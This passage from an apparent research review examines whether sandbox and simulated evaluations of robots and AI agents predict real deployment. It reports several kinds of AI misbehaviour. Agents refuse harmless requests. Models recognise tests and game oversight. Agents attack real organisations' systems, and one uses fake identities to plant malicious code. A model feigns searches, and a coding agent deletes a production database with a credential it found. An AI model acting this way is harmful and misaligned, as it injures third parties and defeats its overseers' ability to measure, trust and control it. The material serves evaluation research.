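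A correction measured on one policy may also be wrong for another. Habitat's wall-sliding rule, for example, inflated scores by 0.07 more for policies trained with it than for policies trained without it, so a correction measured on the second group would have been too small for the first. Further training in the simulator can widen such a gap. Each new policy therefore needs some paired trials of its own, though data from older policies can improve the prediction, as in *X4Val*.

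When failures are rare, very few pairs are informative. If a policy fails in 1% of real trials, there is a 61% chance that 50 pairs will contain no real failure. If the simulated trials in those pairs contain none either, the correction is zero and the estimate is just the simulator's failure rate. The variance formula then makes that estimate look precise, because the observed differences are all zero. But 50 real successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence.

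Simulation also doesn't help if it never produces the failure, as in ManiGuard's Clutter task. The correction would have given the right violation rate there, but it would have relied entirely on the real rollouts. Tests of rare harms on live services also produce too few informative pairs of simulated and real results.

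## Do agents' sandbox scores predict results with live services and real users?

Sandboxes for software agents can imitate websites, tools or people. The evidence is best for simulated people, because researchers have run the same agent on the same tasks with both simulated users and human participants. It is less direct for websites and tools.

### What replica websites leave out

WebArena has 812 tasks on a few websites that researchers run on their own servers. In the original results, an agent based on GPT-4 completed 14% of the tasks and people completed 78%. REAL, a later benchmark, uses simulations of real websites in which the same actions always have the same results. Researchers can reset such sites before every run, so each agent faces the same test.

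Sandbox sites are also easier to use than real ones. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that controlled environments such as WebArena have no pop-ups, cookie dialogs or network delays, and argues that this makes agents look more robust than they are. The WebForge system generates artificial websites with these nuisances added, which makes the sandbox more realistic but doesn't necessarily make its scores better at predicting real-world results.

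Replicas are also open to every agent, while live sites may not be. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two automated programs that openly identified themselves could open the home pages of 555 merchant sites. Neither program could read the page at 105 sites (19%), including 29% of retail sites and 43% of the 35 travel sites. An agent working in a person's ordinary browser may be able to read more of them, so these figures are not failure rates for shopping agents in general.

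Real sites may also lack the information needed to complete a task. In one example, an agent had to book a resort within a budget, but the page did not mention tax, so the agent could not tell whether the stay was within budget. When the researchers assessed 330 merchants with online stores, they could work out the full price at only 18. A replica built around tasks with known correct answers would not test whether an agent stops when it can't find the price.

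### Why scores fell on Online-Mind2Web

By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on the WebVoyager benchmark. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) then tested six agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge the results. Four agents each completed about 30% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56% and OpenAI's Operator 61%.

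WebVoyager also uses live websites, so this drop isn't evidence of a gap between sandboxes and live sites. It came from other changes, including harder tasks. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that only ran a Google search and opened one of the results. It completed 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. In the main tests, they also told the agents not to use Google Search, which removed a shortcut.

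Success depended heavily on the length of the task. On tasks that took a person five steps or fewer, Claude Computer Use 3.7 succeeded 90% of the time and Operator 83%, so live pages alone don't prevent high scores. Average success over the six agents fell by about 32 percentage points for tasks of six to ten steps, and by another 15 for longer ones. The test left out sites with strong protection against bots, which made it easier than the open web in that respect.

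Grading also changed. WebVoyager's automatic judge, a language model, agreed with people on only 74% to 79% of the new runs, depending on the underlying model. It often accepted false claims in an agent's final answer. The choice of judge can change a score a lot even when the runs are identical. Operator scored 61% when people graded it, and 58% and 72% under two versions of the researchers' own automatic judge.

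In WebArena, automatic grading seems to err in the opposite direction. Xue and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier comparison of human reviewers with the benchmark's official rules, on a sample of runs:

| Model behind the agent | Success according to people | Success according to WebArena's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
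| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o under rule-based grading but 9 points lower when people graded the agents. The best agent's lead was also smaller under rule-based grading. Comparing a rule-based WebArena score with a human-graded live score would therefore understate any drop caused by the live site.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 later evaluations on Online-Mind2Web, covering twelve models in two agent programs. The best score was 42%, from GPT-5. Operator had earlier scored 61%, but the two scores are hard to compare because the agent software was different and the websites may have changed.

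### Placing orders on live sites

Most tests on live sites involve finding information, because placing real orders would cause real harm. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to test tasks such as shopping, booking appointments and applying for jobs. An annotator first completes each task and identifies the network request that would make it final. When an agent sends that request, the test software records it and blocks it before it reaches the website.

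An April 2026 test ran eight models on 153 tasks across 144 live platforms, all with the same agent software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks, 33.3%, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model completed. Newer models may do better.

Zhang and colleagues contrast these scores with much higher ones on WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks in virtual machines. Gemini 3 Flash also scored much lower on ClawBench (19%) than on the artificial websites made by Yuan and colleagues (67%). But the tasks, agent software and grading differed too, so the 48-point gap is not an estimate of the effect of live websites.

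Grading errors do not explain the low scores on ClawBench. A language model graded the runs. When people graded the same runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose only from 33.3% to 34.6%, and GPT-5.4's from 6.5% to 8.5%. The grading rules are strict, though, because they can count a run as failed when the website blocks the agent.

Some of the failures came from live conditions, such as agents getting stuck retrying at barriers meant to block bots. A person had completed every task in the same recording setup, so the tasks were possible, but websites may treat a person's clicks and typing differently from an agent's.

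Other failures could have happened in a sandbox too. GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs itself and averaged only 13 actions per task. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stopped acting in 131 runs. Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation step but didn't confirm, and some runs ended because the model refused a harmless request. A replica shop with a "Place order" button could reveal the failure to confirm, unless the agent recognised the test and acted differently.

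Blocking the last request also means ClawBench is not a completely live test. It can show that an agent submitted the right details, but not whether the shop would have accepted them or what the agent would have done if its card had been declined. ClawBench also excludes tasks with several irreversible steps, because blocking a single request would not make them safe.

### Measuring the effect of live conditions

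Neither Online-Mind2Web nor ClawBench includes matched replicas of its websites, so neither provides a correlation between sandbox and live scores. Their results fit either a sandbox that ranks agents correctly but overstates their success or one that ranks them badly.

In a paired evaluation, researchers would run several agents on copies of pages and on the live originals at about the same time, with the same agent software, time limits and graders. The difference between each agent's success rates on the copies and the originals would estimate how live conditions affect that agent.

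Such a study should record blocked access separately. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that an agent may fail on a live site because of its own limitations, or because the site blocked it or omitted information it needed. Researchers could also add bot checks, pop-ups and delays to the sandbox copies one at a time, as robot researchers did when they switched off individual parts of their simulators. If adding bot checks closed most of the gap between sandbox and live scores, better page navigation would do little to improve live results.

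### Tools imitated by a language model

ToolEmu uses a language model to simulate the tools an agent calls, which avoids the extensive programming needed to build a working copy of a bank's payment system or a building's door locks. When the agent calls a tool, the model generates a plausible response based on the tool's description and the earlier calls. Another model checks the record for risky actions. This makes it easier to test agents with many different tools, but it leaves out the real tools' code, stored data and faults.

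Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced the emulator ToolEmu in 2023 and asked people to check its results. The reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it identified would be valid in the real world. The agents were early ones, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but the study is a useful example of how to validate an emulator.

The figure is roughly the share of flagged failures that people found believable. It does not measure how often those failures would recur with the real tools, and it leaves out failures that the emulator never produced. For example, a real payment system might accept a transfer but time out before confirming it, and the agent might then pay again. An emulator that always returns a clear confirmation would miss this failure, even if the failures it did produce were believable.

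A more direct check would send the agent's recorded calls to a real tool through a test account and compare the responses with the emulator's. The comparison would have to continue after the first difference, because one unexpected error message can change what the agent does next. It would also need to include runs rated safe in the emulator.

### Customers played by a language model

In tau-bench, a benchmark published in 2024, an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. It can look up and change records but must follow company rules. A language model plays the customer, using written instructions that describe what the customer wants. The agent succeeds if the final database exactly matches the expected one and its replies include any required information.

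Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customer with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used every task in the benchmark and compared the participants with 31 language models. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used fewer tasks but recruited people from four countries:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
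|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 115 retail and 50 airline | 18 retail |
| Participants | 451 people in the US | About 40 people in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth, from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Model behind the agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulated users | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

In both studies, the participants received written instructions and played the customer in a chat window.

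### What Zhou and colleagues found

Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look more successful than it was with people. The largest overstatement was 14 percentage points. This is too big to be sampling noise, because the human figure comes from 495 conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points. With four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people, the agent succeeded less often than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

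Simulated customers were more polite than human ones and gave more information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages contained a polite expression and 1% were three words or shorter, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. In one task, a participant returning an air purifier answered a request for details with just a name and postcode. The participant took eight turns to finish the conversation, while GPT-4o took three.

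Human and simulated customers also reacted differently when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent brought up the wrong reservation. The human participant rejected it and repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, said it was unsure which reservation was right, and told the agent to add bags to the one it had found. An agent tested only with simulated customers like this would get little practice handling an irritated person who won't explain the problem.

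Zhou and colleagues describe simulated users as an "easy mode" for agents. The behavioural differences make this plausible, but they are a poor guide to which simulator predicts success accurately. To measure prediction errors, the researchers sorted tasks into five difficulty groups and calculated

$$\text{error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)-\hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|$$

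where $n_b$ is the number of tasks in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of tasks, and the two $\hat p$ values are the agent's success rates with simulated and human users. Comparing groups of participants with each other gave an error of 0.081, so even another group of people would not have predicted the results perfectly.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched that figure, although its behaviour was among the least human-like of the general-purpose models, averaging 49 out of 100 on the study's four measures. GPT-5.1 averaged 72 but had an error of 0.172. Across the 27 general-purpose models, the correlation between human-like behaviour and prediction error, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.03. The error estimates are noisy and could hide a moderate relationship, but there is no sign that the most human-like simulator would give the most accurate success rate.

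Making a simulator more human-like is also difficult. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration, then tested it on 50 tasks. Its politeness moved closer to people's, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as they did. Its prediction error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

### Which users does a simulator represent?

Seshadri and colleagues found that results also depend on which model plays the user. They ran the same agent on all 115 retail tasks with four different models as the user. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If two companies test their agents with different simulated users, a difference this large could make the worse agent score higher.

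The comparison with people used 18 of those tasks. The researchers had run every task five times with a simulated user and chose three tasks at each possible success rate, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average had to be 50.0%. With only five runs of each task, that average also has a standard error of about 4 points. The lower success rate with US participants, 45.2%, is therefore weak evidence that simulated users made the tasks easier.

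Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks, which the agent never completed with simulated users but completed 30.8% of the time with US participants. Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the agent can fail a task five times in a row by chance. If true success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, tasks with $k$ successes in five runs would have an average true rate of $(k+1)/7$, which is 14% for tasks with no successes and 86% for tasks with five.

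On that assumption, even a perfect simulator would show an average error of nearly 9 percentage points across the six difficulty levels. The study found an error of 15.1 points for US participants, so chance could account for much of it. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap on the tasks where the success rate was 60% in simulated runs but only 39% in conversations with people, though that group contained just three tasks.

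The differences between participant groups are better evidence, because every group is compared with the same simulated results. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for White participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% for Black participants who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The difference between dialect groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

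The simulated average was thus almost exactly right for one group and about 11 points too high for the other. A company that tested its agent only with simulated users would not notice that the agent served some customers much worse. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the prediction error for speakers of African American Vernacular English by 4.9 points but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

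Simulation also gave a misleading picture of why conversations failed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible:

| Failed conversations with | Agent responsible | User responsible | Both responsible | Other cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 22 | 18 | 1 | 4 |
| Human users | 11 | 28 | 5 | 1 |

The failures with human users suggest that the agent needs to notice misunderstandings and missing requests, as well as avoid its own mistakes. An engineer who saw only the failures with simulated users would concentrate on the agent's mistakes.

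### How real are the human results?

A participant following a script may overlook part of the instructions, and tau-bench then counts the task as failed because the database is wrong. A real customer returning their own air purifier is less likely to forget what they wanted. Some of the failures blamed on users may therefore come from the role-play, in which case the agent would do better with real customers than in these studies.

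A different bias could make the human results too high. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to remove conversations in which participants had not followed the task properly, but agents in live services also have to deal with confused or careless customers.

The automatic score is also a doubtful measure of success. Participants judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those scored as successes. Either judgement could be wrong, since a customer may be pleased with a refund that company rules forbid, and a database check can reject an acceptable alternative. Later audits also found faults in some of tau-bench's tasks and scoring.

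Each study tested only one agent with people, so neither shows whether simulated users rank agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues also ran five of the simulators with a second agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no people talked to that agent. The simulators' ranking by human likeness stayed largely the same. Simulated customers could still be a good way to choose between agents, unless they help some agents more than others, such as those that rarely ask questions.

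### Realism and repeatability

Live tests also have serious disadvantages. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier benchmark based on real websites, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. If a score on live sites changes over six months, it can be hard to tell whether the agent or the web has changed. Sites may also show different layouts to different visitors, or block one agent but not another.

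Live tests are expensive to repeat. Running Claude Sonnet 4.6 once through ClawBench cost about $1,150 in model fees, an average of $7.51 per task. Each model attempted each task once, so a success rate near 25% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The test therefore can't reliably rank the second- and third-place models, which scored 26.1% and 24.2%. In a sandbox, researchers can repeat every task from the same starting state until this error is small.

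Zhu and colleagues recommend fixed environments for comparing models. They argue that live tests support different claims and that neither kind of test can replace the other. A live test can compare complete agents, including their software for memory, planning and recovering from errors, if all of them are tested under the same rules. Researchers can check whether a result holds more widely by testing the same agent on a fixed copy of the web, on copies from different dates and on the live web.

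This division makes it clearer what each score means, but a company with only a sandbox score still has to decide how far to trust it. When a benchmark is updated, Zhu and colleagues recommend running some of the same agents on the old and new versions to see whether scores shift evenly and rankings stay the same. Researchers could help by running the same check on a replica and its live original.

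Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. As long as these people resemble the agent's actual customers, developers could use their conversations to correct the simulated success rate, just as a few real trials can correct a robot's simulated score.

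## Do agents behave in a sandbox as they do in deployment?

A robot policy can behave differently in simulation because the images look wrong or because it has learned to exploit the simulated physics. A language-model agent may act differently because it infers from its instructions, files and tool responses that someone is testing it. Adding detail to the sandbox may not prevent this, because a few leftover clues can be enough. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI reports that, although the researchers had taken some precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one of the human operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place.

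### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

An agent that recognises a test doesn't distort the score unless it also changes its behaviour. Suppose an agent does something harmful in a share $h_R$ of runs that it takes to be real and a share $h_T$ of runs that it takes to be tests. If it recognises a share $a$ of tests, and never mistakes real use for a test, the test will understate the real rate of harm by

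$$h_R - \big[a\,h_T + (1-a)\,h_R\big] = a\,(h_R - h_T)$$

With $h_R$ = 10%, $h_T$ = 2% and $a$ = 80%, the measured rate would be 3.6% instead of 10%. If the agent behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, the error is zero even when it recognises every test. The error can also be negative, because an agent may be more willing to do damage when it thinks nothing real is at stake. The test then overstates the danger.

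To measure whether a model can tell tests from real use, researchers give it finished transcripts and ask which of the two each comes from. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied the same kind of measure to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They counted explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend. In a separate search, they counted metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored.

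| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations with a regenerated reply | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
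| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The classifier identified nearly every conventional test, mostly from obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it wrongly flagged as tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The classifier was a separate copy of GPT-5.2 that read the whole transcript and answered a direct question about it. The result therefore shows that the model can tell tests from real use, but not that it noticed while working. In the tests for cheating, the classifier identified every transcript as a test, but only 1.2% contained an explicit remark about an alignment test. No such remarks were found in the programming and mathematics tests, but this is less informative because those are not alignment tests.

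Whether awareness changes behaviour is harder to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates metagaming from what it calls oversight gaming, where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. The measurement still depends on what the model writes down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If stated awareness falls from one model to the next, the newer model may be noticing fewer tests or only writing about them less.

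Researchers can get better evidence by rerunning the same task with different clues about whether it is real and comparing what the agent does. OpenAI writes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and cites work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3. Experiments that vary the clues need careful design. An agent that sees a clue that a company is real may also infer that it has no permission to attack that company, and either inference could change its behaviour.

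### Forecasts from real conversations

Another approach is to remove the clues by testing on real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations between users and an existing OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same graders checked the model's real conversations, so the researchers could compare the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the observed ones.

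The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the observed rates, but their method included an improvement made after that model's release. The other comparisons were retrospective.

On average, the predicted rates were too high or too low by a factor of 1.75. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, their correlation with observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But this correlation pools behaviours with very different rates, so it has the same weakness as robot correlations that pool easy and hard tasks.

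A fairer test is whether the method beats simpler forecasts. For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 of 13. Compared with assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, the new method was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and no better overall on the measure that the researchers had chosen in advance.

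Williams and colleagues point out that their method was more accurate than last year's rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours their method, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor in these cases. A developer also can't know before release which behaviours will change. The method's main advantage is therefore that it can predict a change at all, which last year's rate cannot.

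The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Large errors remained even though the users' requests were now the same. If the test software had matched the live product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their test software differed from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this.

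The method left out ChatGPT's business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also generated only one reply per conversation, so it couldn't show how a user and the new model would influence each other over several turns. The same graders produced the predicted and observed rates, so a kind of misbehaviour that they always overlook would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

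Rare harms are also hard to find by sampling. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers would have to look for such failures with deliberately difficult cases, but models recognise those cases most easily as tests.

Outside researchers can't obtain OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat results still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

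### Agents that use tools

Regenerating a reply is much harder when the agent can edit files and send requests, because the results depend on the state of other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. They worked from about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. For each task, they gave the second model the original recording, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

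They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The result is impressive but covers only one judge, and the researchers had refined the imitator's instructions against that judge over eight rounds (they had also refined the judge's instructions). A newer model may detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

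OpenAI used a simulation of this kind before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Both rates are simulated, so they are evidence about which model behaves better in the simulation, but they don't show how often Astra misbehaves in real use.

### Taking a real system for an exercise

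An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the company's models that may have done this. Each model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on. In six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

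In July, Anthropic attributed this mainly to the faulty set-up. It wrote that the models had believed their targets were part of the exercise, and that the newest one had stopped once it recognised a real system. Anthropic's evidence was mostly the models' written reasoning.

In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It had since rerun them from various points in the recordings, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of them:

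| Model | Reasoning during the incident | Action | Result of the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Continued | Attacked much less often when clues indicated that nobody had authorised it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Noticed signs of the real internet but concluded that it was simulated | Continued | Stronger signs of reality made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
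| Internal research model | Took the internet for a replica, then concluded that the target was real | Stopped | Continued the attack in most reruns |

Mythos 5 is the most troubling case. Early in the run, it reasoned that its plan would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual tool responses without the rest of the recording, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that the responses came from a real system. Some of that difference could be reasonable, because those copies had not seen the instructions saying there was no internet access.

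In the reruns, which are stronger evidence, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm more often as the signs that the setting was real became clearer, but it attacked about as often as before. This suggests that its actions didn't depend mainly on its stated belief that it was in a simulation, but doesn't establish that it knew the truth and concealed it. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and says that measurements of the model's internal activity only weakly suggest a mismatch with what it wrote.

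Judging an agent by one run is risky, as the case of the internal research model shows. In July, the fact that it stopped looked like a sign that newer models behave better, although Anthropic cautioned that it would need more tests to be confident. The reruns suggest that the model may have stopped by luck.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted this way only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. A simulation alone can't show whether they would stop if the target were real, in which case the test overstates the danger, or would wrongly conclude that a real system was simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

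### AISI's live and simulated runs

AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models had to solve a security exercise on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents real internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

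Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are uncertain because the runs were few and not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

The agents' instructions also make the results harder to interpret. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to think it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding its intended limits. AISI says it can't be certain when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world.

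In September, AISI published results from a full simulation, in which even the internet targets were artificial. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

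It would be a mistake to conclude from the two sets of results that simulation exaggerates the danger, or that agents have become more dangerous since July:

| | Live-internet runs | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the main result | Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| What AISI counted | Runs with any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
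| Who could stop an attack | Real people, such as the maintainer | Simulated people and systems |
| Result | 10 of 122 runs (8%), all models together | 29.2% of Astra's runs |

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both, but its results don't provide a paired comparison either. The 3% and 6.3% measure different things in different set-ups, and one live run out of 35 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 15%.

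AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the September results, since Astra may have behaved differently after noticing that its surroundings were artificial. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The result might have been different if a real supervisor had said no. But Astra occasionally completed attacks even after AISI rewrote the instructions to allow only the listed local systems, so unclear limits can't fully explain the attacks.

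A paired test would give the same models the same exercise and instructions in a sandbox and in a live setting, and count the same actions in each. In the live setting, agents could read real websites while software intercepted anything they tried to send, much as ClawBench blocks the final request of an order. Researchers would also need to vary what they tell agents about whether the internet is real. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the environment or from what the agents had been told.

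## How can one measure whether a safeguard tested in a sandbox works on live services?

A company that lets agents issue refunds or manage databases needs to predict the safeguard effect, which is how much harm a safeguard will prevent on its live service. The agent's sandbox score doesn't measure this effect. In ManiGuard, simulated scores predicted a robot's real task success well but hardly predicted its real violations.

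If $h_{\text{off}}$ and $h_{\text{on}}$ are the shares of otherwise equal runs that end in harm with the safeguard off and on, the absolute effect is $h_{\text{off}}-h_{\text{on}}$ and the relative effect is $1-h_{\text{on}}/h_{\text{off}}$. Suppose a safeguard gives these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Harmful runs, safeguard off | Harmful runs, safeguard on | Prevented per 1,000 runs | Relative reduction |
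|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 20% | 2% | 180 | 90% |
| Live service | 1.0% | 0.6% | 4 | 40% |

In this example, dangerous actions are 20 times rarer on the live service than in the sandbox, because developers write sandbox tasks to provoke them. For that reason alone, the safeguard would prevent 9 harmful runs per 1,000 instead of 180. It also works less well on the dangerous actions that do arise, so it prevents only 4. The company therefore needs live records to find out how often dangerous actions arise in ordinary use. The sandbox can at best show the relative reduction in harmful runs, and here it overestimates that too.

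### From a dangerous action to lasting damage

The relative reduction depends on several steps, each of which can work differently on a live service. Let $p$ be the share of runs in which the agent attempts an action that would do harm if nothing intervened. The safeguard detects a share $d$ of these actions and stops a share $s$ of the detected ones in time. Of the actions that go ahead, someone fully undoes the damage in a share $u$. Then

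$$h_{\text{on}} = p\,(1-d\,s)\,(1-u)$$

and, if nobody undoes anything when the safeguard is off, $h_{\text{off}} = p$. The formula assumes one dangerous action per run at most, and that the safeguard doesn't change how often the agent attempts one. The following values produce the 90% and 40% reductions:

| Per 10,000 runs | Sandbox | Live service |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action attempted | 2,000 | 100 |
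| Detected | 1,600 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
| Stopped in time | 1,600 (100% of those detected) | 25 (50%) |
| Went ahead | 400 | 75 |
| Damage undone | 200 (50% of those that went ahead) | 15 (20%) |
| Ended in harm | 200 | 60 |

By measuring each step separately, a developer can see which one to fix. Raising live detection to the sandbox's 80% would increase the live reduction only from 40% to 52%, because half of the detections would still come too late. Making every detection timely instead would increase it to 60%, and undoing half of the remaining damage instead would increase it to 62.5%. A developer who knew only the total might spend months on the classifier, even though improving it would help least in this case.

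### How live services break the steps

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. In the hosting service Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent had decided a deletion would help fix an unrelated problem. It found an access token on the user's computer and sent the command to Railway's programming interface (API), which accepted it as it would any command with a valid token.

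Railway already had a safeguard for this mistake in its dashboard, where users had 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately. A test of the undo button in a copy of the dashboard would have passed every time, because it wouldn't have covered deletions through the API. Railway says it later recovered all the data, though that doesn't make up for the outage. It has since given API deletions the same 48 hours (Railway, 2026).

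Another part of the problem was that the token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project. A sandbox normally contains only the credentials its designers put there, whereas a developer's computer may hold forgotten ones. A safeguard that restricts the agent's own credentials can therefore seem sufficient in the sandbox but fail when the agent finds other credentials.

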